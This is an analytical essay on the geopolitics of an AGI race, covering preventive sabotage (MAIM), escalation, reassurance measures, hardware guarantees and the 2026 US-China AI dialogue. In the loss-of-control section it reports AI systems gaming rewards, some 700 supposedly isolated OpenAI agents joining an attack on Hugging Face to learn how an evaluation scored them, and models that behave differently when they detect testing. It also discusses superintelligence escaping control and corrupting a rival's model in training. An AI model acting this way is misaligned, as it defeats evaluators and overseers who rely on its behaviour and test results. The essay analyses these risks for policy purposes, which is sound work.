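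Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew an awkward implication from the RAND study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025). He quotes its finding that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. The danger therefore depends on what leaders believe, and a campaign to convince them that AI will transform the balance of power could make war more likely. Clark doesn't conclude that anyone should keep leaders uninformed. Leaders who have never thought about the subject might also panic if they discovered it during a crisis.

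If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, lagging states will feel they have time to catch up and will be under less pressure to attack. The American military's slow adoption of AI is therefore a modest source of stability.

*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical Risks in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence") considers that uncertainty about the gap may both strengthen and restrain a state's urge to undermine a rival's AI programme. A government that can't tell how close its rival is may fear the worst, but it also can't be sure that an attack is necessary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the RAND volume that contains Fearon's chapter, includes a debate over whether the greatest danger lies in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter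 that faster development could make relations more stable. Speed would shorten the ambiguous period, but in the commitment-problem model a faster shift in power is what causes war.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the fear of attack could help keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They claim that a great power would sabotage any rival that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that nobody would dare to try because everyone knows this. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. To keep it stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some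 of what goes on inside them, and tell one another in advance how they would escalate.

Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act before its rival's superintelligence exists, when it can't be sure that the rival will succeed. A nuclear-armed state doesn't have to act on a guess, because it can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate.

Critics responded within weeks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) did so in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked in *Refining MAIM* what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney later collected the strongest objections and replies in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, including a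 response from Hendrycks and Khoja, and added some of his own. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but the same logic would apply if the roles were reversed.

One objection is that nobody can say how much AI progress should trigger sabotage. A nuclear strike is a single event, but AI research is automated gradually, as Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic suggests. There is no obvious share of automated research at which Beijing should resort to sabotage such as cutting cables, and the country in the lead could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify a response.

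Delaney replies that threats can work without a precise red line. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably send more drones if it knew they would not be shot down. A saboteur can also start with small attacks and show over time how serious it is. These replies are reasonable, but vagueness is much more dangerous when a misjudged training run could start a war between nuclear powers than when a misjudged flight means Russia loses a drone.

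A saboteur also has to know how far its rival has got. Katzke and Futerman, two critics of racing, think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide because its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. Delaney likewise expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American companies can keep Chinese spies out. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the software inside has suddenly improved, and even a spy with full access might not know how the new system would change the balance of power. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, so China might see American progress and still not react.

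Sabotage is most plausible when a dangerous lead opens over months or a few years. If AI improved from human level to superintelligence in days, a rival might not notice in time to act, while if it took many years, the leader might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

Sabotage might not work, because the leader could spread its computing over many sites or bury it. Delaney replies that computing is still very concentrated, and that moving it would take money and time, so the follower might catch up in the meantime. A saboteur might also succeed without destroying anything, by corrupting the leader's model during training or merely claiming to have done so. The leader might then be afraid to trust the model with military work.

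A single successful act of sabotage would only delay the leader. Delaney counts sabotage as serious if it causes a delay of at least six months, which would erase a four-month lead and most of an eight-month lead, provided the saboteur's own programme kept going. But holding the leader back for three years, at six months per success, would take six successes. If each attempt had an 80 percent chance of working without starting a wider war, the chance of all six doing so would be only about 26 percent.

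The disagreement extends to whether data centres should be protected. According to Clark, the RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because an attack that is unlikely to succeed is less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient whatever course the race takes. But Delaney points out that someone who wants sabotage to deter a race should prefer data centres that rivals can reach, and should even avoid the highest level of computer security. **Hardening a data centre protects it from attack, but it also weakens the threat of sabotage that was supposed to deter the race.** Hardening takes years, and a rival that sees it under way may decide to attack before it is finished.

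### The risk of escalation

The United States could carry out a preventive attack or be the target of one. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considered what Washington should do if China were about to develop AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he discussed infiltrating or hacking the Chinese systems and thought that a cyber attack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called his last option, destroying data centres with missiles and bombs, the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.

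The headline makes this sound more like a recommendation than it was. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a furious editorial in the state-run Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and suggested that the report's ideas could make it into official policy. The reaction shows a difficulty with the advice to discuss escalation openly, since people who hear that an attack is an option may conclude that someone is planning it. But we can't tell from an editorial how the Chinese government would respond to an actual bombing.

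In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf during its war with the United States. This makes the idea of attacking a rival's data centres less outlandish than it was when Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed it. But Iran was already at war and the buildings were not on American soil, so the strikes are a weak precedent for a peacetime Chinese missile attack on a data centre in Texas.

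The threat has to be believable as well as frightening. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might think China was bluffing. Starting with small attacks would help convince the Americans, but it would also give them time to strengthen their defences and prepare a response. He also thinks a saboteur that kept racing to develop its own AI while it attacked would probably provoke the United States into escalating. If the saboteur offered to stop its own programme as well, Washington could back down more easily.

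Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three will happen.

The same numbers put the chance that China carries out such attacks and the United States refuses to back down at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, an implication he doesn't draw. Many of those cases might stay limited to hacking and cut cables, so this doesn't contradict Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. Still, a one-in-six chance of a determined sabotage campaign against a nuclear power that won't give in is a worrying risk to stability. Delaney's definition also leaves out the best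 outcome, in which the threat works without being carried out, because it counts only cases where attacks occur.

These figures are one analyst's guesses, and most of the published criticism comes from a few institutes, including RAND, for which Burdette, Mueller and Mazarr were all writing. Their doubts about sabotage rest on evidence that Hendrycks and his co-authors also have, and the two sides disagree mainly about how leaders would behave in a situation that has never occurred. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls the idea of mutual sabotage compelling but would rather rely on restraint, assurance and resilience than on threats of preventive war.

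### When winning the race brings no advantage

So far the argument has assumed that whoever builds superintelligence can use it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) question this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then the race would be self-defeating. They take no position on whether it would give such an advantage.

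Some argue that if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a rival would have strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. In the first case, the rivals would not be racing. The second is unlikely for such a large project. In the third, the rivals must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

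Tighter security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the leader's research have more reason to attack. In one set of war games that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were losing the race regularly went to war. Players in a game risk nothing, though, so the results are better evidence that people find the reasoning persuasive than of what a government would do.

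A leader that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Superintelligent AI might pursue unintended goals, either because its designers specified their aims badly or because it learned something other than what they tried to teach. Katzke and Futerman argue that the kind of lead countries would race for makes this danger worse. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To get that far ahead of other countries' systems, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to find out whether the methods for controlling one version still work on the next.

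**The leader needs a wide lead to have time for safety work, but a wide lead frightens its rivals more than a narrow one would.** Amodei's idea of slowing down by the length of the lead would give up some of the advantage to make time for that work. It would also reassure rivals if they could see the slowdown.

Some evidence of the control problem already exists. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of the rewards they were trained to seek, and cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation scored them. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible. It could still contain them, so this was far from a permanent loss of control. But a company that was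 this slow to notice would be in trouble if its systems were far more capable. Rendall and colleagues add that the best models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring.

Nobody knows how likely a permanent loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and his co-authors, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 percent or more. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either way. The case against racing can hold without certainty, as long as the risk of permanently losing control is large compared with the risk of letting a rival go first.

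Loss of control also changes the calculations of the state that is behind. Delaney observes that a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China than one that obeyed. In the two-period model, A had a 0.9 chance of winning now and 0.3 later, and it preferred peace when the joint costs were 0.6. Suppose those costs are split equally, so that A can expect 1.5 from attacking and at best 1.6 from waiting. Now add a chance that B's AI escapes and leaves nothing to divide in the second period, and assume that a war would stop B from building it. If that chance is more than one in six, A does better to attack. **The risk of losing control makes winning worth less to the leader, but gives its rival more reason to fight.**

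It should also make the leader more willing to stop, but that depends on how the leader compares the dangers. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds it. Anything that convinced the United States that the chance of China building it was below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

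They model this as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Their illustrative payoffs to one of the two states are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + *q*. It should hold back if *q* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. This result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone, which reflects Katzke and Futerman's view that even an unopposed race would probably end badly. If racing alone were worth 9, the state should hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. If racing alone were worth 11, the state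 would race whatever it expected its rival to do. That would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did.

Two RAND papers draw a similar line between racing and cooperating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* weighs the benefit each side expects from moving first against the risk it sees in racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Game theory can't measure how large those risks are, so two governments could accept the same analysis and still make opposite choices because one trusts its engineers more.

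Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, *q* may already be high enough for the United States to hold back. But American officials would have to believe this about China, and the president's public position in September 2026 was that whoever wins AI wins.

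## Reassurance, and stability once one side is ahead

A state that pulls far ahead in AI has to convince its rivals that it won't use its power to destroy them. It can promise not to, but the rivals know the promise will be easiest to break when the lead is largest. They fear what Patell and Guest call *trampling*, the use of a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show in advance that it would not do this. They ask for the sake of American security, since a frightened rival might attack first.

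A rival fears being trampled only if it thinks that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose China gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, so that it sees a 12.5 percent risk overall. If China would attack at any risk above 10 percent, the United States only has to lower China's estimate of the third chance from 50 percent to below 40. If China were certain of the first two, the United States would have to lower that estimate to below 10 percent. **A rival needs less reassurance when it is less sure that a decisive lead is coming.** A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs the promise of restraint to last only until then.

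### Why an aggressive leader would make the same promises

On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not seeking the "strangulation" of China or regime change, but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). China can't learn much from the denial, because a government that did want to strangle China would say the same.

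A leader can't prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive leader would match whatever a peaceful one spent. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 units to any leader, and dominating the world afterwards is worth another 100 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a peaceful one. The peaceful leader would pay up to 50 to calm its rivals, and the aggressive one up to 150. Patell and Guest find the same flaw in costs that a leader pays in instalments, if it has to pay them whatever it does later.

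**A penalty reassures rivals only if the leader can avoid it by keeping its promise.** If attacking would cause the leader to lose assets worth 120, an aggressive leader that stood to gain 100 from the attack would hold back. A peaceful leader would lose nothing, because it would not attack.

Two problems remain even then. Powerful AI might make domination worth 300 instead of 100, or make the country so rich that it no longer cares about the 120. The country's leaders also change. If each new president had a 10 percent chance of being willing to dominate other countries, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of the next five would be willing to.

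### What the leader could offer

Patell and Guest's proposals range from ordinary diplomacy to devices that nobody has built.

| Measure | Why a rival might believe it | What it costs the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular talks | Breaking a pledge would damage the leader's reputation | Little, unless it breaks the pledge |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Their past decisions are evidence of what they want | A smaller choice of officials |
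| AI models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | Someone would have to remove the rule or get round it | Refusals that may obstruct legitimate work |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | More people could object to misuse | Some secrecy |
| A larger role for Congress before a first strike | The president would find it harder to act alone | Speed and freedom of action |
| Escrow, in which a third party holds American assets | The leader would forfeit the assets by attacking | Control over the assets |
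| Active shields, weapons that fire only at an aggressor | The weapons could not start a war | Their offensive use |
| Automatic degradation, which destroys or locks key assets after a first strike | Nobody would have to decide on the punishment | The risk of a false alarm |

Training models to refuse to design weapons of conquest is difficult. Users often find ways around such rules, and anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it cheaply. The rule would not stop a model from doing ordinary research that someone later turns into a weapon. It would also have to survive in every later model the AI helps to build. Engineers could use any method they found for making rules permanent to lock in a bad rule.

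American law on the use of force leaves large gaps. Presidents have ordered limited strikes without asking Congress, and in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation only for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike by machines, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Closing these gaps could help reassure a rival, though new rules for AI weapons might also lead it to expect such weapons.

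As a form of escrow, Patell and Guest suggest placing many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. American companies would use them remotely, so the United States would still benefit from its deposit while the host held it. But in November 2026 President Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a scheme today, and are not sure that it should.

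The electronic locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for active shields. They stop an unauthorised officer from firing, but not the government that holds the codes. Another difficulty is that even a purely defensive weapon, such as a missile shield, can make a first strike more tempting.

### What a chip could prove or refuse

A rival would trust these promises more if it could check them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This *guarantee processor* could certify what the chip had done, for example by signing a record of how much computing went into a training run. It could also block the chip from running anything that broke agreed rules.

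Countries might use such chips for two kinds of guarantee. A *balance-of-power guarantee* would keep any one country's AI from getting too far ahead, perhaps by limiting the size of training runs. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leader stay ahead but keep its AI from helping to attack other countries. The first is easier to check because the amount of computing can be measured, although better methods could still widen the gap under the same limit. A leader would probably prefer the second because it gives up less, but the second requires AI that reliably refuses to help with such attacks, which nobody can yet build.

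Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One solution is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever they disagree. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be impossible to open. But it should not build the other's guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw might let it switch off the other's chips.

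Inspectors would have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand and always recognised an altered one, their chance of catching a cheat would depend on how many devices the cheat had altered:

| Altered devices | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This would work well against a secret data centre full of altered chips, but it would do little to stop someone from taking a model out of the system, because a single altered device may be enough for that.

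Most of this scheme does not exist yet. Companies already sell chips with some security features, but they designed those features for commercial customers, not to withstand rival states with large budgets. Physical protection against tampering is less mature than encryption. The scheme would also need an international body and a register of chip factories, chips and data centres. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop, so a leader could gain and use a decisive advantage before it was ready.

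Chips made before then are another problem. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, the old chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But they would still provide as much computing as the whole world had at the start, so countries would still have to keep track of them.

### Why a leader might accept limits

A limit that slows only the leader benefits the country behind it. The leader gains from a limit only if the harm it avoids outweighs the advantage it gives up. Suppose the leader would lose 20 units of advantage under the limit, and the equivalent of 200 in a catastrophe such as a preventive war or a loss of control over AI. The limit is worth accepting if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. If the rival cheats, the leader still loses the 20 units but may gain much less safety.

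Leading states have accepted limits that preserved their position. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, and Japan 315,000. It saved the two leading navies from an expensive race and kept them ahead of Japan, which resented the ratio and left the system in 1936. AI capability has no measure as convenient as tonnage on which to base a similar limit.

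A leading country may also give up a technology that would help weaker countries more than itself. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, after some of his advisers had argued that poorer states might learn from American research how to make a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. The United States kept its nuclear deterrent, so it lost little even though the Soviet Union later cheated. Limits on AI that helps people make pathogens might appeal to Washington for similar reasons. Limits on the size of the best models would be much harder to accept, because those models are the source of the American lead.

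China has its own reasons to refuse a limit on AI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, notes in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit that froze the gap would rule that out. The same disagreement exists over nuclear weapons, where Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

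The leader could become more willing to negotiate if it came to fear its own AI more than its rival's, or if it expected to lose its lead and wanted to negotiate while it could still influence the terms. Better inspection would also help, since the leader would lose less if its rival cheated. Talks can be useful even without an agreement. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) think talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses, though this gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

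### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for these alerts and to continue what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

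The channel needs a rule for when to use it. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more warnings but also reveal more about each side's mistakes. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

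Governments also depend on what their companies know, and OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or dates. Public accounts of the summit describe the two leaders' promises but don't establish that officials met separately to compare testing methods.

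Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement is close to what Patell and Guest call cheap talk, because neither leader would lose much by breaking it.

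The United States was also trying to widen its lead. On 16 November, three days before the summit, it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems right, and Washington's position isn't necessarily dishonest, since two rivals can both want to avoid an accident. But a channel for reporting accidents doesn't reassure China about what the United States would do deliberately.

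### Is a world with one dominant power peaceful?

If one country established a lasting lead, the danger of preventive attack might pass. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one dominant power is peaceful. Great powers used to fight over who would lead. After the Cold War, the United States was so far ahead in military, economic and technological power that no rival could hope to win such a contest. Other major states also had less reason to fight one another, because none could risk making an enemy of the United States.

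Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that this argument covers only wars between great powers. A weak state on bad terms with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it, so it may seek nuclear weapons or fight rather than submit, and the dominant power may then attack it. Monteiro counted the United States as being at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Most of those years come from the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the figure depends heavily on one decade. It also measures years at war rather than deaths, and a war between great powers could kill far more people than all the wars he counted.

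The two arguments are compatible, because one dominant power may prevent the largest wars and still fight many smaller ones. The 2026 war on Iran fits Monteiro's argument better, because overwhelming American superiority did not prevent the war or make Iran give in.

Rapid AI progress weakens both arguments. Wohlforth's depends on a lead so large and obvious that nobody is tempted to challenge it. A lead of four to eight months in AI models is neither that large nor that obvious, especially if companies keep their best models secret. **An AI lead could be large enough to frighten rivals without being clear or lasting enough to discourage them from challenging it.** A decisive lead might end the contest, but rivals would first have time to try to prevent it.

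Monteiro assumes that major powers with nuclear weapons feel safe, so that only weaker states have reason to fight. If AI made China or Russia doubt that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, that country would share the weaker states' fears and have far greater means to act on them. AI could also make small wars more common by letting the dominant power send drones instead of soldiers, because voters may tolerate a war more easily when none of their own people die in it.

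### One leader, two near-equals or many

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) considers a wider range of outcomes through eight scenarios, which differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. They include futures in which the United States and its allies come out ahead and others in which their adversaries do, as well as futures in which AGI spreads widely, AI takes control, or development stops. The report presents the scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts.

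The researchers consider centralisation one of the main influences on the outcome, because a few large projects could give one country a big advantage, while wide access would strengthen many actors, including small groups. This is plausible, but it is based on their judgement rather than data. The scenarios are more useful for testing policies than for predicting the future. For example, export controls might help the United States if progress depends on huge data centres, but do little if good models run on ordinary computers.

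| Who has advanced AI | Main route to instability | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | Rivals attack before the lead is complete, or the leader later fights weaker states that resist it | Restraint that others can check |
| Two near-equals | Each fears falling behind, cuts corners and misreads the other in a crisis | Nuclear forces that can survive an attack, and reliable communication |
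| Many capable actors | One of them causes a disaster by accident or on purpose, and nobody is sure who did it | Strong defences and ways to trace attacks |

The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will cause a disaster. If each of ten actors had a 2 percent chance of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 percent. The ten would also have 45 bilateral relationships to manage, while two rivals have one. With a single leader, fewer actors could cause a disaster, but nobody outside the leading country could stop it if its government became reckless or a small group seized power there.

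Two states with nearly equal power can watch and deter each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. That balance rested on submarines and missiles that took years to build, so neither side could overturn it in a month. But the lead between two AI powers might change hands with each new model. A government that had just fallen behind would then have to decide whether to wait for its own next model, without knowing how far ahead its rival would be by then.
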